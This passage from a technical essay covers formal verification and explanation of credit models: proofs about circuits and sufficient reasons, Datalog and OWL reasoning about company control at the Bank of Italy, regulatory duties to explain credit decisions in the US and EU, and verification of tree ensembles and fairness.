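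A credit model should be easier, since it may have a few dozen inputs instead of hundreds of pixels, and each input needs only one verifier call. Elsaleh and colleagues' addition to Marabou, which reuses conflicts between calls, also applies here, because finding sufficient reasons was one of their three test tasks. But letting each feature vary over its full range makes more neurons unstable than a small ε does. The times above are therefore only a rough guide.

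### Applicants who can't exist

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the free features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose everyone with an income of 0.3 or less has a debt of at least 0.25. The proof that income isn't a sufficient reason for the refusal used an applicant with an income of 0.3 and no debt, and no such person would exist. Approval at that income requires a debt of 0.2 or less, so every real applicant with an income of 0.3 would be refused, and income would be as good a reason for the refusal as debt.

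Impossible combinations can't make a reason false, since a rule that holds for all combinations also holds for the real ones. But they can make a reason longer than necessary or hide another reason, as happened here with income. If the bank can write the restriction as a formula, it can solve this by having the verifier consider only applicants who satisfy it. Nobody has a formula for which images are realistic. Shapley values have a similar weakness, because the average for an income of 0.3 also includes people without debt.

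### Explaining the mechanism

Sufficient reasons relate inputs to a decision but don't show how the network computes it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that computation by working out what the parts of the network do. Its explanations are often persuasive accounts supported only by experiments, so researchers have looked for ways to prove them.

One way to check an explanation is to see whether it shortens a proof. The earlier proof that the credit model's decision is monotone in income was short because it used a simple description of who gets approved instead of going through the combinations of neuron states.

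In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. They proved that a model's accuracy over all possible lists was at least a certain value. The simplest proof runs the model on every list, which takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave guaranteed minimums closer to the true accuracy.

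The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't account for. It introduces small errors, and the proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, so they add up. The same problem loosens interval bounds in deep networks, and it would probably be much worse in a large language model.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove statements about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the output of every part outside the circuit with a fixed value, often zero, and compare the result with the full network's. They usually do this on sample inputs, which can be misleading. For the credit applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the second neuron outputs 0, so the first neuron alone appears to be a perfect circuit. But for an applicant with income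 0.9 and debt 0.3, the full model scores 0.4 and the circuit scores 0.6.

Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's for every input within ε of the chosen ones. They put the network and the circuit side by side, much like the two copies used for monotonicity, and give the pair to the verifier α,β-CROWN. They then try removing one part of the circuit at a time, and keep each removal if the verifier can prove that the requirement still holds.

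They compared this with the same procedure guided only by samples. Each circuit had to work for three test images and everything within ε of them. In the classification tasks, the three images were of the same class.

| Task | Parts in the network | ε | Kept by sampling | Sampled circuits that hold for all nearby inputs | Kept by proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
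| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits hold for all nearby inputs by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so sampled circuits often failed because they lacked a few parts. But the guarantee covers a very small neighbourhood. On the digits, raising the neighbourhood's size, ε, from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

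In the classification tasks, the guarantee only limits how much the circuit's score for the right class can differ from the network's, so the circuit could still choose a different class. When the team required the right class to keep a higher score than any other class on the digits, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. The proved circuits needed 12.0 neurons on average, compared with 5.2 for the sampled circuits.

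Deleting one part at a time can also stop too early. If two parts cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so the procedure keeps both. This can happen with circuits because adding a part can make a circuit less faithful, but it can't happen with sufficient reasons, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed.

Hadad and colleagues recover the stronger guarantee by requiring a circuit to work for every combination of values that the removed parts could take on inputs from a given region. Setting those parts to zero is arbitrary, since some may never output zero in the real network. If the region includes the inputs being explained, and values from different inputs can be freely combined, deletion ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed.

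Meeting the requirement about removed parts takes a lot of computing time even on its own. For the CIFAR-10 network, finding each circuit took about 90 minutes, and the circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

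## Writing the decision as explicit knowledge and checking it

The bank could avoid having to explain a network by writing its decisions as explicit statements from the start. These statements would form a knowledge base, which combines facts about particular people and companies with general axioms or rules. A reasoner, a program that derives what follows logically from the statements, would then decide each case. Italy's central bank uses a reasoner to work out ownership and control among companies. The rules for control are short enough to go through in full.

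### Axioms, facts and rules

Description logics are a family of languages for writing axioms. They have names for individuals, for concepts (kinds of individual) and for roles (relations between two individuals). Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, use a university as their example. One of their axioms is "every professor is a researcher with a tenured position", and one of their facts is that Mike is a professor. A reasoner can conclude that Mike is a researcher. An axiom for the bank might be

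Subsidiary ⊑ Company ⊓ ∃controlledBy.Company,

which means that every subsidiary is a company and that some company controls it. The symbol ⊑ stands for "is a kind of", ⊓ for "and", and ∃ for "some". If the facts list B as a subsidiary, the reasoner concludes that some company controls B, even if nobody has recorded which one.

The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the standard format for such axioms. Its main version, OWL 2 DL, is a description logic with many more constructions, such as "or", "not", "only" and "at least three". But OWL can't add up numbers from several facts, so it can't express a rule about who holds a majority of votes.

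Datalog, a database language, can be extended to do this. A Datalog rule has conditions and a conclusion, and the reasoner adds the conclusion to the facts whenever the conditions hold. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new, a procedure called the chase. The Bank of Italy developed an extension called Vadalog with the University of Oxford and TU Wien. Vadalog adds sums, comparisons and conclusions that refer to "some company" without naming it.

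### When a fact is missing

Suppose the knowledge base has no information about who controls company D, and someone asks whether D is independent. A Datalog system answers yes, because it makes the closed-world assumption that whatever it can't derive is false. OWL uses the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown, so an OWL reasoner can't answer either way.

OWL also allows one thing to have two names. Suppose an axiom limits each company to one parent, and the data lists both A and E as parents of B. The reasoner infers that A and E are the same company, though the bank may have expected an error message. The reasoner reports a contradiction only if the bank has also stated that A and E are different.

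The closed-world assumption is convenient if the records are complete, but risky otherwise. *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) gives a trading rule that accepts an order unless the database lists the market as closed at that time. If somebody forgets to record a closure, the system accepts orders it should refuse. Banks use this kind of rule. *Use of Knowledge Graph and Reasoning in the Financial Crime and KYC domain*, a talk on checking customers for financial crime, describes rules that create relationships between entities when data is missing.

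A system can also keep "unknown" as a separate answer. Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) did this in *OntoKG-EQ* when they checked which English health-care providers met a 92% threshold in the waiting-time statistics for August 2026. Of 533 providers, 91 met it and 441 didn't. The remaining provider had no usable figures, so the system listed it as unavailable instead of filling in a zero.

### Who controls company C?

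The Bank of Italy's definition of control assumes that every share carries one vote. A company controls another if it directly owns more than half of it, or if the companies it controls own more than half between them, counting its own direct holding too. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger (2025), in *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System*, write this as three rules. With one name shortened, they are:

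```
1. Owns(x, y, s)  →  Votes(x, y, y, s)
2. Controls(x, z), Owns(z, y, s), x ≠ y  →  Votes(x, z, y, s)
3. Votes(x, z, y, s), total = sum(s), total > 0.5  →  Controls(x, y)
```

Votes(x, z, y, s) means that x commands a share s of the votes in y through z. For a direct holding, z is y. Recording z prevents a counting error. Without it, if A commanded 25% of the votes in C through each of two subsidiaries, the two facts would be identical and Datalog would keep only one.

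Now suppose the database contains three facts: A owns 60% of B, A owns 30% of C, and B owns 25% of C. The reasoner derives that A controls C, and the proof is a tree with those facts at the ends of its branches:

```
A controls C                        rule 3: 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55
├─ A has 0.30 of the votes in C     rule 1
│  └─ A owns 0.30 of C              fact
└─ A has 0.25 more by way of B      rule 2
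   ├─ A controls B                  rule 3: 0.60
   │  └─ A has 0.60 of the votes    rule 1
   │     └─ A owns 0.60 of B        fact
   └─ B owns 0.25 of C              fact
```

Rules 2 and 3 use each other's conclusions, so the reasoner can follow chains of ownership of any length. Using sums in this kind of recursion can cause problems because a total might change after the reasoner has used it. Vadalog avoids this by using sums that can only grow, so once A's total has passed one half, it stays above one half.

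If B sells its stake in C, the third fact no longer holds. A's votes in C drop to 30%, so A no longer controls C, although it still controls B. Removing either of the other two facts would also end A's control of C. But suppose A also owns all of company D, which owns 30% of C. A then has 85% of the votes, and any two of the three stakes in C are enough for a majority, so ending A's control would require removing two of them. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Reactive Company Control that handles such changes without recomputing everything. It finds the conclusions that depended on the old fact and derives them again if another ownership path supports them.

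Control is different from a claim on profits. In the original example, A's direct and indirect ownership of C is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45, so A has 55% of the votes but only 45% of the economic interest. Economists call the 45% figure integrated ownership. The difference matters to governments that want to stop foreign takeovers. Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, proposed using rules like these to work out whether a share purchase would give the buyer control of a strategic company, in which case the Italian government could veto the purchase. Their graph of Italian companies had about 7 million nodes, two thirds of them people.

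The Bank of Italy uses a newer system, KG4VIG, in production to compute integrated ownership for a graph of about 182 million nodes. The textbook formula inverts a matrix with a row for every node, which would exhaust the computer's memory. In *Datalog-based Reasoning for Banking Supervision*, Bellomarini, Bernardini and colleagues therefore apply the formula only within groups of companies linked by circular ownership, the largest of which has about 1,000 members. Vadalog rules then combine the results. The computation takes about three hours, and supervisors can expand any result on screen to see each step.

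### Turning a proof into text

The proof tree already explains why A controls C, but few analysts read Datalog. In their 2024 paper, Baldazzi and colleagues describe a program that translates such proofs into English:

1. A glossary gives a phrase for each kind of fact, such as "x owns s shares of y".
2. The program uses these phrases to turn each rule into a sentence of the form "Since …, then …".
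3. For a particular conclusion, it traces the proof back to the database and fills in the names and numbers.

One sentence for the example would be "Since A controls B and B owns 0.25 shares of C, then A controls 0.25 of C via B." The full text is accurate but tedious, so a language model rewrites it.

The rewriting can lose information. In the paper's example, A owns 56% of B and B owns 62% of C. The original text compares both figures with one half, while the model's version compares only the second. The omission is harmless there, but Colombo and Ceri (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, warn that explanations written by language models may leave out critical steps. They instead analyse the rules in advance, find the finite set of patterns that proofs can follow, and prepare a fluent template for each. They guarantee that the explanations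 are correct and complete, and no confidential data has to leave the bank.

### Finding mistakes in a knowledge base

Suppose the bank adds an OWL axiom that only companies own shares, to keep its ownership data tidy. In OWL, this means that anything that owns shares is a company. The database lists Maria as a person and records that she owns 10% of B. The reasoner concludes that Maria is a company instead of rejecting the entry.

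The bank can catch mistakes like this by having someone who knows the subject read the new conclusions. The best-known cases come from SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 axioms. Franz Baader and colleagues reported that one version classified finger amputation as a kind of arm amputation. The conclusion did follow from the axioms, so the reasoner was working correctly.

The reasoner can detect Maria's case by itself if the bank adds an axiom that nothing is both a person and a company. The knowledge base then becomes inconsistent, so its statements can't all be true. The bank has to fix this before using any results, because every statement follows logically from a contradiction, including "this applicant qualifies for a loan". Reasoners also check whether each concept could have any members. If the bank defined a sole trader as a person who is also a company, there could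 be no sole traders, but the knowledge base would stay consistent until somebody entered one.

To locate the cause of a conclusion, the reasoner looks for a justification, a minimal set of statements from which it follows. One method is the deletion procedure from the previous section, applied to statements instead of features. For the contradiction about Maria, this leaves four statements:

- Maria owns shares in B.
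- Anything that owns shares is a company.
- Maria is a person.
- Nothing is both a person and a company.

A person still has to decide which one is wrong. Here it is the second, but a contradiction could equally come from a data-entry error. A conclusion may also have several justifications, as A's control of C did once A owned D. A repair has to break every justification, and there can be exponentially many.

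None of these checks reveals what the knowledge base lacks. To find gaps, developers write competency questions that the finished system must be able to answer, such as "Which companies does A control?" Nasir and colleagues set five questions about stock markets before they built their system, and included only the concepts and rules needed to answer them. They also checked whether the evidence shown to users was enough to establish each result. In an early version, it was enough for 19 of 21 findings. The other two findings were correct, but the evidence left out trading volumes on which they depended.

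Finally, the bank can run two reasoners and compare their answers, since reasoners have bugs too. In 2015, the 14 reasoners in the OWL Reasoner Evaluation, a competition on real ontologies, disagreed often enough that the organisers used a majority vote to decide which answers to count as correct. A majority can be wrong, especially if several reasoners share code, as two network verifiers did in the case described earlier. Michael Lee and three colleagues proposed a better method the same year. When reasoners disagree about a conclusion, one that accepts it must produce a justification, which is a small set of statements that people or other reasoners can check. The method uncovered bugs in several popular reasoners.

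### FIBO, a shared ontology for finance

The Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO) uses OWL to define financial concepts such as bonds, their issuers and their maturity dates. The EDM Council, an industry association, maintains it and publishes updates every quarter. If one department says "client" where another says "counterparty", both can refer to the same FIBO concept.

EDM Council's *Financial Industry Business Ontology* (FIBO) reports that scores of institutions use it. The uses it lists are mostly data management: combining databases, standardising terms, reporting consistently to regulators and supplying data for risk analysis. Deciding who gets a loan is not among them. FIBO could give the bank a definition of a borrower, but the bank would have to write its own lending rules. Nasir and colleagues similarly argue that, for financial analysis, FIBO covers the concepts but does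 not by itself provide a route from a question to the evidence for the answer.

Keeping a shared ontology correct takes continual work. In one quarter, according to the EDM Council's release notes, developers broadened the definition of a ticker symbol and moved rules specific to the United States out of the general ontology of securities restrictions. The notes describe the new US ontology as an incomplete set of examples to extend, so a bank that relied on it for compliance would have to add whatever was missing.

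### Is explicit knowledge easier to check?

For a computer, the answer depends on the language. The table compares the worst cases:

| Problem | Worst-case difficulty | Main restriction on the language |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a ReLU network | NP-complete | |
| Reasoning in OWL 2 DL | N2EXPTIME-complete | |
| Reasoning in OWL 2 EL | polynomial time | no "or", "only" or counting |
| Reasoning in OWL 2 RL | polynomial time | can't conclude that some unnamed thing exists |
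| Answering queries in OWL 2 QL | polynomial in the amount of data | no "or", no chains of relations |
| Answering queries in Warded Datalog± | polynomial in the amount of data | limits how rules combine unnamed things |

N2EXPTIME-complete problems are provably harder than NP-complete ones, so in the worst case, reasoning in full OWL 2 DL is harder than verifying a network. Any method for OWL 2 DL must sometimes take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology. Without the restrictions that define OWL 2 DL, OWL is undecidable. Reasoners usually work well on real ontologies, but verifiers also work on many real networks.

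The restricted languages, which the OWL standard calls profiles, have lower worst-case complexity. SNOMED CT uses a logic close to EL. Vadalog's core is Warded Datalog±, for which *VADAOrchestra* (2026) gives the polynomial bound in the table. That bound assumes a fixed set of rules and doesn't cover all of Vadalog. A program that combines arithmetic with recursion may never stop, for example if a rule adds 1 to a number and then applies itself to the result.

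Explicit knowledge also has advantages unrelated to speed. People can read the axioms and object to them. A lending officer could challenge "one share, one vote", but not a weight of 0.33. The requirement and the system also use the same vocabulary. "Company" is already a concept in the knowledge base, whereas a requirement for a vision network would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. And each positive conclusion can come with a proof that is easy to check, like the one for A and C, while for networks the verdict that is easy to check is "violated".

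Negative conclusions are harder to confirm. To establish that A doesn't control C, a checker needs every relevant holding and has to confirm that no rule can add anything more.

These proofs also concern one set of facts, whereas a network verifier proves a property for every input in a set. The equivalent for a rule base is a property that holds for every possible database. The requirement that no company has two controllers fails this test whenever A controls B and B controls C, because A then also controls C. A corrected version is that if two companies control the same company, one of them controls the other.

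This is true whenever the recorded holdings in each company add up to at most 100%. Suppose X and Y both control C. Each has more than half of the votes, so at least one holding counts towards both totals. If that holding belongs to X, Y must control X. If it belongs to Y, X must control Y. If it belongs to a third company, both X and Y control that company, and the reasoner must have derived this before it derived control of C. The same argument then applies to the third company, but it can't repeat forever because each round moves to an earlier step of the derivation.

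People can find proofs like this for three rules, but no algorithm can settle all such questions. For example, it is undecidable whether two recursive Datalog programs always give the same answers. An algorithm can decide this for two ReLU networks, such as the credit model before and after retraining, so recursive rules can be harder to verify than a network when a property must hold for every input. The bank can avoid this problem if its lending rules don't refer back to their own conclusions, and most lending rules probably wouldn't need to.

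### The credit model as two rules

The two-neuron credit model approves an applicant exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- Income exceeds debt by at least 0.1.
- Debt is at most 0.45.

The earlier proof that the decision is monotone in income relied on this description. In each of the two triangles where the network approves anyone, it tests only one of the two conditions, but whenever that one holds, so does the other. In the bottom triangle, income and debt add up to at most 1, so if income exceeds debt by at least 0.1, debt is at most 0.45. In the right triangle, they add up to at least 1, so anyone with debt of at most 0.45 has income of at least 0.55, which exceeds debt by at least 0.1. Elsewhere debt is at least as high as income, so the condition that income exceed debt by at least 0.1 fails.

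Verification is almost trivial in this form. Intervals and linear bounds couldn't prove that the network approves everyone with income of at least 0.6 and debt of at most 0.4. With the rules, income minus debt is at least 0.2 for these applicants and debt is at most 0.4, so both conditions for approval hold.

The rules also make the effect of retraining visible. When the second neuron counts two and a half times as much, the first condition stays the same and the second becomes

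1.5 × income + 3.5 × debt ≤ 2.4.

Because income now adds to a total that must stay below a limit, the retrained model can decline an applicant for earning more. At debt 0.3, the limit on income is 0.9, so the model declines the applicant with income 1. A loan officer could notice this by reading the rule, without running a verifier.

But even here, the rewriting describes only the decision and not the score, so the bank could not use it to set interest rates. Standard OWL can express the limit on debt but cannot compare an applicant's income with their debt, so the bank would need Datalog or a precomputed difference. A rule that subtracts debt from income in floating-point arithmetic also makes the same rounding errors near the cut-off as a neuron does.

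For a realistic network, this method would not produce readable rules. Each activation pattern gives its own linear condition. Even if few of the possible patterns occur, each condition would be a weighted sum of every input, with long decimals for weights. Thousands of rules with 30 terms each would be no more readable than the network. The two rules above are clear because the network was tiny and had round weights. In practice, the bank would write its rules from scratch, and these would lead to different, perhaps worse, decisions than the network's. A later section compares the two.

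### False facts and wrong axioms

A valid proof from a false fact can lead to a false conclusion. If somebody enters B's stake in C as 2.5% instead of 25%, A's total drops to 32.5% and the system no longer reports that A controls C. Nasir and colleagues found similar scaling errors when they audited their financial source data. Out-of-date records can make the system report control that no longer exists. If D buys A's 60% of B and nobody deletes the old entry, both A and D appear to control B. A check could help here, because the recorded holdings in B add up to 120%.

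Under the company-control rules, a missing holding can hide control but can't create it, because adding holdings can only raise the totals. Bellomarini and colleagues describe the Bank of Italy's 2018 data as high quality, but they left out a small number of companies that they couldn't identify or that lacked important attributes. If B were one of those companies, the system would miss A's control of C with no sign of the error.

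Axioms can be wrong as well. If A's 30% of C were non-voting shares, the assumption of one vote per share would be false. Only 70% of the shares would carry votes, and B's 25% would give it about 36% of the votes, so A wouldn't have a majority.

The 2024 paper by Baldazzi and colleagues contains a smaller mistake. The paper describes a European Central Bank regulation under which two companies have a "close link" if one has an integrated ownership of at least 20% in the other, but the paper's formal rule requires more than 20%, so it misses a stake of exactly 20%. No consistency check would find this, and every proof that uses the rule is still valid. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the sentence with the formula, which would be impossible with a network's weights, but it was published anyway.

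Few studies have measured how often large ontologies contain wrong statements. In 2015, Jonathan Mortensen and colleagues had medical experts and paid online workers check 200 relationships in SNOMED CT, each stating that one concept is a kind of another. The online workers found 39 serious errors that nobody had noticed before, such as the classification of septic shock as a soft-tissue infection. That is almost a fifth of a small, selected sample, so the rate for the whole ontology may be quite different. Neither SNOMED CT's professional maintainers nor its use of a logic that allows fast reasoning had prevented these errors.

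## Choosing between a learned model and explicit rules in a bank

Errors in a medical ontology can go unnoticed for years, but a lender finds out fairly soon which borrowers repaid. This feedback makes learned models attractive for credit. Banks get much weaker feedback on money laundering, because nobody tells them what they missed. When a bank applies a written regulation, the right answer is mostly in the text. It may therefore make sense to use a different approach for each task.

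### What a lender has to show

US supervisors want evidence that a bank's models work. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as reviewing a model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It doesn't call for formal proof or set enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

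The guidance covers only complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes that don't use such theories. The credit network therefore counts as a model. If a loan officer wrote the two equivalent rules as bank policy, they probably wouldn't count, even though they approve the same people as the network. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the bank's chatbot. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

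Applicants have a separate right to reasons. Under Regulation B, a US lender that declines an application must be able to give the specific principal reasons, and "your score was too low" isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It can't leave out a principal reason, even if the link to creditworthiness looks odd. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

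In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices, including one on refusals based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons still applies because it is in the regulation itself.

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, and they can give different results. Both were designed for scorecards, traditional credit models that add up points for each feature. Suppose a scorecard gives 0, 20 or 40 points each for income and low debt, and the bank approves anyone with at least 60 points. It declines an applicant who gets 20 for each, a total of 40.

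| | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 32 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 35 | 25 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 2 points short on income and 12 short on debt, so debt is the main reason for the rejection. Compared with people who just passed, they are 15 points short on income and 5 short on debt, so the main reason is income. The bank can list both features when there are only two, but with 30 it has to choose, and the comparison group it uses may determine which reasons the applicant hears.

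The comparison with all applicants gives exactly the scorecard's Shapley values, −2 and −12. No feature's points depend on another feature, so the order in which the features are revealed makes no difference. A network has no points for each feature, so the bank needs another method that gives similar results. A verifier can prove that a reason is sufficient, but reporting one such reason may not be enough. The applicant with income 0.05 and debt 0.9 had two minimal reasons for refusal, and a lender that reported only the one its program happened to find could leave out a principal reason.

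### Credit scoring under EU law

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't require formal proof. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will apply to a bank's system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether routine retraining counts as such a change could matter a lot to lenders.

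The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that score only companies or mainly detect fraud from the high-risk category. They also exclude systems that only set prices, even if they use a credit score, but a system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets prices is high-risk. Adding a loan officer to the process doesn't exempt a system. The bank's credit network would therefore be high-risk if it approved loans and also set interest rates. A separate pricing program that charged a richer applicant more, as in the earlier example, would not be.

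A decision written as explicit knowledge may still fall under the Act. The 2026 amendment added a list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and the list includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". The Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That exclusion probably covers the two credit rules but not an ontology whose reasoner derives new conclusions.

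*Article 86* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) entitles people affected by a high-risk system's decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them this right.

Data-protection law often applies to credit scores. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted this restriction broadly. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which calculates scores that lenders use. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The restriction can therefore apply to a credit agency even when the lender makes the final decision.

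The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment. The company that made it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient. An expert appointed by another court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that the customer could check the information.

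The CJEU didn't go that far. In a passage quoted by the website datenschutz notizen, it held that people can ask for an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula alone wouldn't qualify. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A verifier can prove this kind of counterfactual explanation, as with the earlier applicant whose debt had to fall from 0.9 to 0.2. The court didn't require a proof, but the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, stresses that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision, which will be difficult for someone who can't check the explanation.

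In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a simpler score that uses twelve defined criteria (BBVA, *The new SCHUFA score*) instead of the previous 250 (IamExpat, *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*). The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) still describes complaints from people whose ratings fell from excellent or very good to "good" or even "sufficient" although their finances hadn't changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. People who can see how a new score works may still reasonably ask why it treats them differently from the old one.

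### Do simpler models predict worse?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that lenders often don't need a complicated model. For tables of meaningful features, she argues, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can't match it everywhere, since otherwise the explanation could replace the model.

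In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to predict which applicants for home-equity credit lines would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. The data covered about 10,000 applicants, with 23 features each. FICO wanted teams to build a black box and explain it, but Rudin's team instead built a transparent model that groups related features, calculates a risk for each group and combines the results. It was as accurate as the neural networks the team tried, and both got roughly three in four cases right.

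This doesn't rule out a small difference, because with 2,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 74%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. Even a much smaller improvement can save a bank money. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loans and loses €5,000 on each default. If a better model lowers the default rate from 3.0% to 2.9% without reducing lending, the bank saves €500,000.

Broader comparisons tend to favour combinations of many decision trees. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Several ensembles beat logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards, and the team recommended random forests as the new benchmark. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2021) found that XGBoost performed best. XGBoost adds up the outputs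 of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Deep networks did no better than shallow ones and took far more computation to train.

Newer studies have found smaller differences in accuracy between types of model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 68,500 training runs. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated benchmark, found that neural networks had caught up with boosted trees when given enough computing time and combined into ensembles.

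For small tables, a network may now be the most accurate choice. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a bank's past loans and the new application together as input and predicts the outcome without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed carefully tuned tree ensembles. But a transformer whose input includes the whole loan history is far beyond what exact verification methods can handle.

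Most of these studies use public datasets, some with only 1,000 loans, so the bank should compare the candidates on its own data. If an additive model performs within the margin of error of the best candidate, there is little reason to choose one that is harder to check.

### Proofs for scorecards and trees

Scorecards and additive models are very easy to verify. Their score is

s = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

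where each function depends on one feature. If each feature can vary freely within its range, the lowest score is the sum of the functions' lowest values. Interval propagation is therefore exact, unlike for the credit network, because each feature appears only once and a single applicant can have all the lowest values. To check monotonicity, the bank only has to look at one curve at a time. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, and these bring back a little of the original difficulty.

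Tree ensembles need more work. Suppose the bank adds the outputs of two trees and approves applicants who score at least 0.1:

- Tree A gives 0.2 if income is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise.
- Tree B gives 0.05 if debt is at most 0.4. If debt is higher, it gives −0.2 for incomes of at least 0.6 and −0.05 for lower incomes.

The bank wants to prove that it declines everyone with debt above 0.4. Adding the highest outputs of the two trees gives 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is too high to prove this. But no applicant can get both outputs, because tree A gives 0.2 only for incomes of at least 0.8 and tree B gives −0.05 only for incomes below 0.6. The highest score an applicant can get is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the property holds.

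Each leaf of a tree covers a box of possible applicants, and a verifier searches for the worst set of overlapping boxes, one from each tree. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common point. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used this property to turn the search into a graph problem, in which leaves are points and overlapping leaves are connected. The method can stop early and still return a sound bound. Checking the robustness of a single tree takes time proportional to the tree's size. For ensembles, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) showed that the exact problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case ensembles are no easier to verify than ReLU networks.

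The two trees also break monotonicity. At debt 0.5, raising income from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the score from −0.05 to −0.2. Common training programs such as XGBoost can prevent this. If the developer specifies that higher income must never lower the score, the program rejects any split that would give the higher-income side a lower output, and limits later splits so that they can't undo the ordering. Every tree is then monotone in income, and so is their sum. If the ensemble is monotone in every feature, one run gives the lowest score in a box, as with a monotone network.

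These constraints seem a good compromise for credit. They keep most of the flexibility of boosted trees while guaranteeing a property that loan officers and applicants care about. But nobody can follow a sum of several hundred trees, so the bank still needs a method for choosing the reasons it gives to applicants.

### Verifying fairness

Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fairify*, set out to verify individual fairness, the requirement that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. They used 25 neural networks for three standard datasets: German Credit, which contains 1,000 loan applicants, Bank Marketing, which is about who accepts a bank's offer, and Adult, which is about who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their tool works in three steps:

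1. It divides the possible inputs into many boxes.
2. Within each box, it finds neurons that are always off and removes them.
3. It gives the smaller network to an SMT solver, which either proves the box fair, finds a pair of people treated differently, or runs out of time.

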